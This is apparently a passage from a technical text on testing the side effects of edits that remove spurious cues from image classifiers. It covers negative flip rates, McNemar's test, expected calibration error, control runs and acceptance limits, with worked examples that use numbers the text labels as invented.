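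The reverse experiment measured how much each block contributed to representing the cue. On Waterbirds, the last layer contributed less than 1% in every design, so almost all of the contribution came from earlier blocks. For hair colour in CelebA, about 60% came from the block just before the last layer, while for a watermark on small pictures it came mostly from earlier blocks.

Work by Tsoy and Konstantinov suggests that muting units or changing a weight at the end of a network can't restore core information that never reached that point, though they didn't test edits to finished networks. A developer who makes the edit stronger to compensate may only add to the damage.

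### Counting negative flips

None of these editing studies reports negative flips in its main results, and we can't work out how many there were from accuracy alone. If accuracy is $A_0$ before the edit and $A_1$ afterwards, the share of all inputs that went from right to wrong can be anywhere from $\max(0,A_0-A_1)$ to $\min(A_0,1-A_1)$. When RR-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 68.7% to 68.5%, the share could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 31.5%.

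Yan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), which studied what happens when developers replace a classifier with a newer one. They measured the negative flip rate and reduced it by training the new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right.

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 inputs before and after an edit. **The numbers are invented.**

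| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 8,790 | 210 |
| Wrong before | 220 | 780 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.1%, but 2.1% of all inputs change from correct to incorrect. These make up 2.3% of the inputs that the classifier used to get right.

The usual way to compare two classifiers on the same inputs is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong:

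$$\chi^2=\frac{(210-220)^2}{210+220}\approx0.23,\qquad p\approx0.63$$

The test finds no significant difference, but it checks only whether gains and losses are equally common. It would give an even smaller $\chi^2$ for 2,100 losses and 2,110 gains. The developer should estimate the flip rate directly. Its 95% confidence interval here is about 1.8% to 2.4%, so the harm is clearly real even though the net change is not significant.

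### A procedure for testing the damage

Negative flips have different causes, so a developer needs to know which inputs they affect. Some are a predictable result of removing the cue. If a duck's bill is hidden and the old classifier recognized the duck from the lake, a classifier that ignores water may get it wrong. A flip on a picture without the cue, or in an unrelated class, suggests that the edit damaged something else. Another cue could also cause a flip if the removed cue had been offsetting it.

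The developer should save both classifiers' predictions for every test input and compare them in five ways:

1. **Groups.** Measure accuracy and flips for each combination of label and cue. Include the groups where the cue used to help, because those are most of the training data.
2. **Inputs without the cue.** Use pictures in which the cue is absent or neutral, such as birds on plain grey. The predictions and scores should barely change.
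3. **Related classes.** Use the graph to list classes for which the removed concept is core, or which share features with it. After removing water, for example, test "lakeside".
4. **Other classes.** Measure each one separately. The effect can be positive, as when concept-guided fine-tuning improved classes that it hadn't used.
5. **Calibration.** Check whether the classifier's confidence still matches how often it is right.

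Calibration can get worse without any flips. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures and has an average confidence of 90%. If it gives the same answers after the edit with 97% confidence, its accuracy is unchanged but it is now overconfident. The *expected calibration error* measures this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

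Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. In the example, if all the predictions fall into one bin, the error rises from 0 to 0.07.

Small groups limit what these tests can show. If 300 inputs contain no negative flips, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, because

$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

With ImageNet's 50 validation pictures per class, the limit is 5.8%, as in Alavi's audit of 50 edits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods, including P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, with little data and very strong spurious correlations. It found that the validation sets had too few pictures from the rare groups to choose a model and settings reliably. A developer with so few pictures can't properly test for damage in those groups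 either, and may need to collect more first.

### Controls

Retraining a network changes some predictions even when nobody is trying to remove a cue. To find out how many flips the removal itself causes, the developer should compare the old classifier with three kinds of control:

- **Another seed.** Continue ordinary training from the same starting point, with a different random order of examples.
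- **No concept target.** Run the whole repair procedure, including any added pictures, but switch off the part that acts on the cue.
- **A random concept.** Run the repair on an unrelated concept that is about as common as the cue.

Each control needs several runs, and the random control should use several concepts, because one of them may happen to be important. The table shows three possible results for the share of inputs that go from right to wrong. **The numbers are invented.**

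| Run | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair aimed at water | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Another seed | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| No concept target | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Random concept | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

In the first result, almost all the flips come from retraining. In the second, removing any concept does about as much damage, so the method probably removes too much. In the third, the damage is specific to water, which suggests that water's representation overlaps with core features. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one could help with the first problem, a smaller edit with the second, and a more accurate direction for water with the third.

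Edits without retraining need different controls. For P-ClArC, the developer can remove random directions and estimate the cue's direction from different sets of pictures. For sparse autoencoders, the developer can compare the edit with muting random units and with muting none. For single-weight editing, the developer can change other weights by the same amount.

Controls also help when there are many classes. If a developer tests 1,000 classes separately at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to change by chance. To see whether the largest fall in any class after the repair is unusual, the developer can compare it with the largest fall in each control run.

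### Setting limits in advance

The developer should decide how much damage is acceptable before seeing the results, and test on pictures that were not used to choose the strength of the edit. Otherwise the developer can easily pick the setting that looks best and then call its side effects tolerable.

A limit should apply to the top of the confidence interval, not the measured rate. If the limit is a 1% flip rate on pictures without the cue, a repair with no flips in 300 pictures just passes. With one flip in 300, the upper bound is about 1.6%, so the repair fails. The developer would need about 775 pictures to pass with three flips. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a large change.

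The limits can differ between kinds of mistake. In a skin-cancer classifier, calling a malignant lesion benign is usually worse than the reverse, so it should have a stricter limit. The limit on total flips should also include flips attributed to retraining on the basis of the controls, since a user whose correct answer becomes wrong is no better off if a random seed caused the change.

The test should also require a minimum improvement on the target cue. The conditional correction of VGG16 did not change accuracy on clean birds, so it would have met almost any limit on lost accuracy, but the corrected classifier still misclassified nearly three quarters of the birds with a green box.
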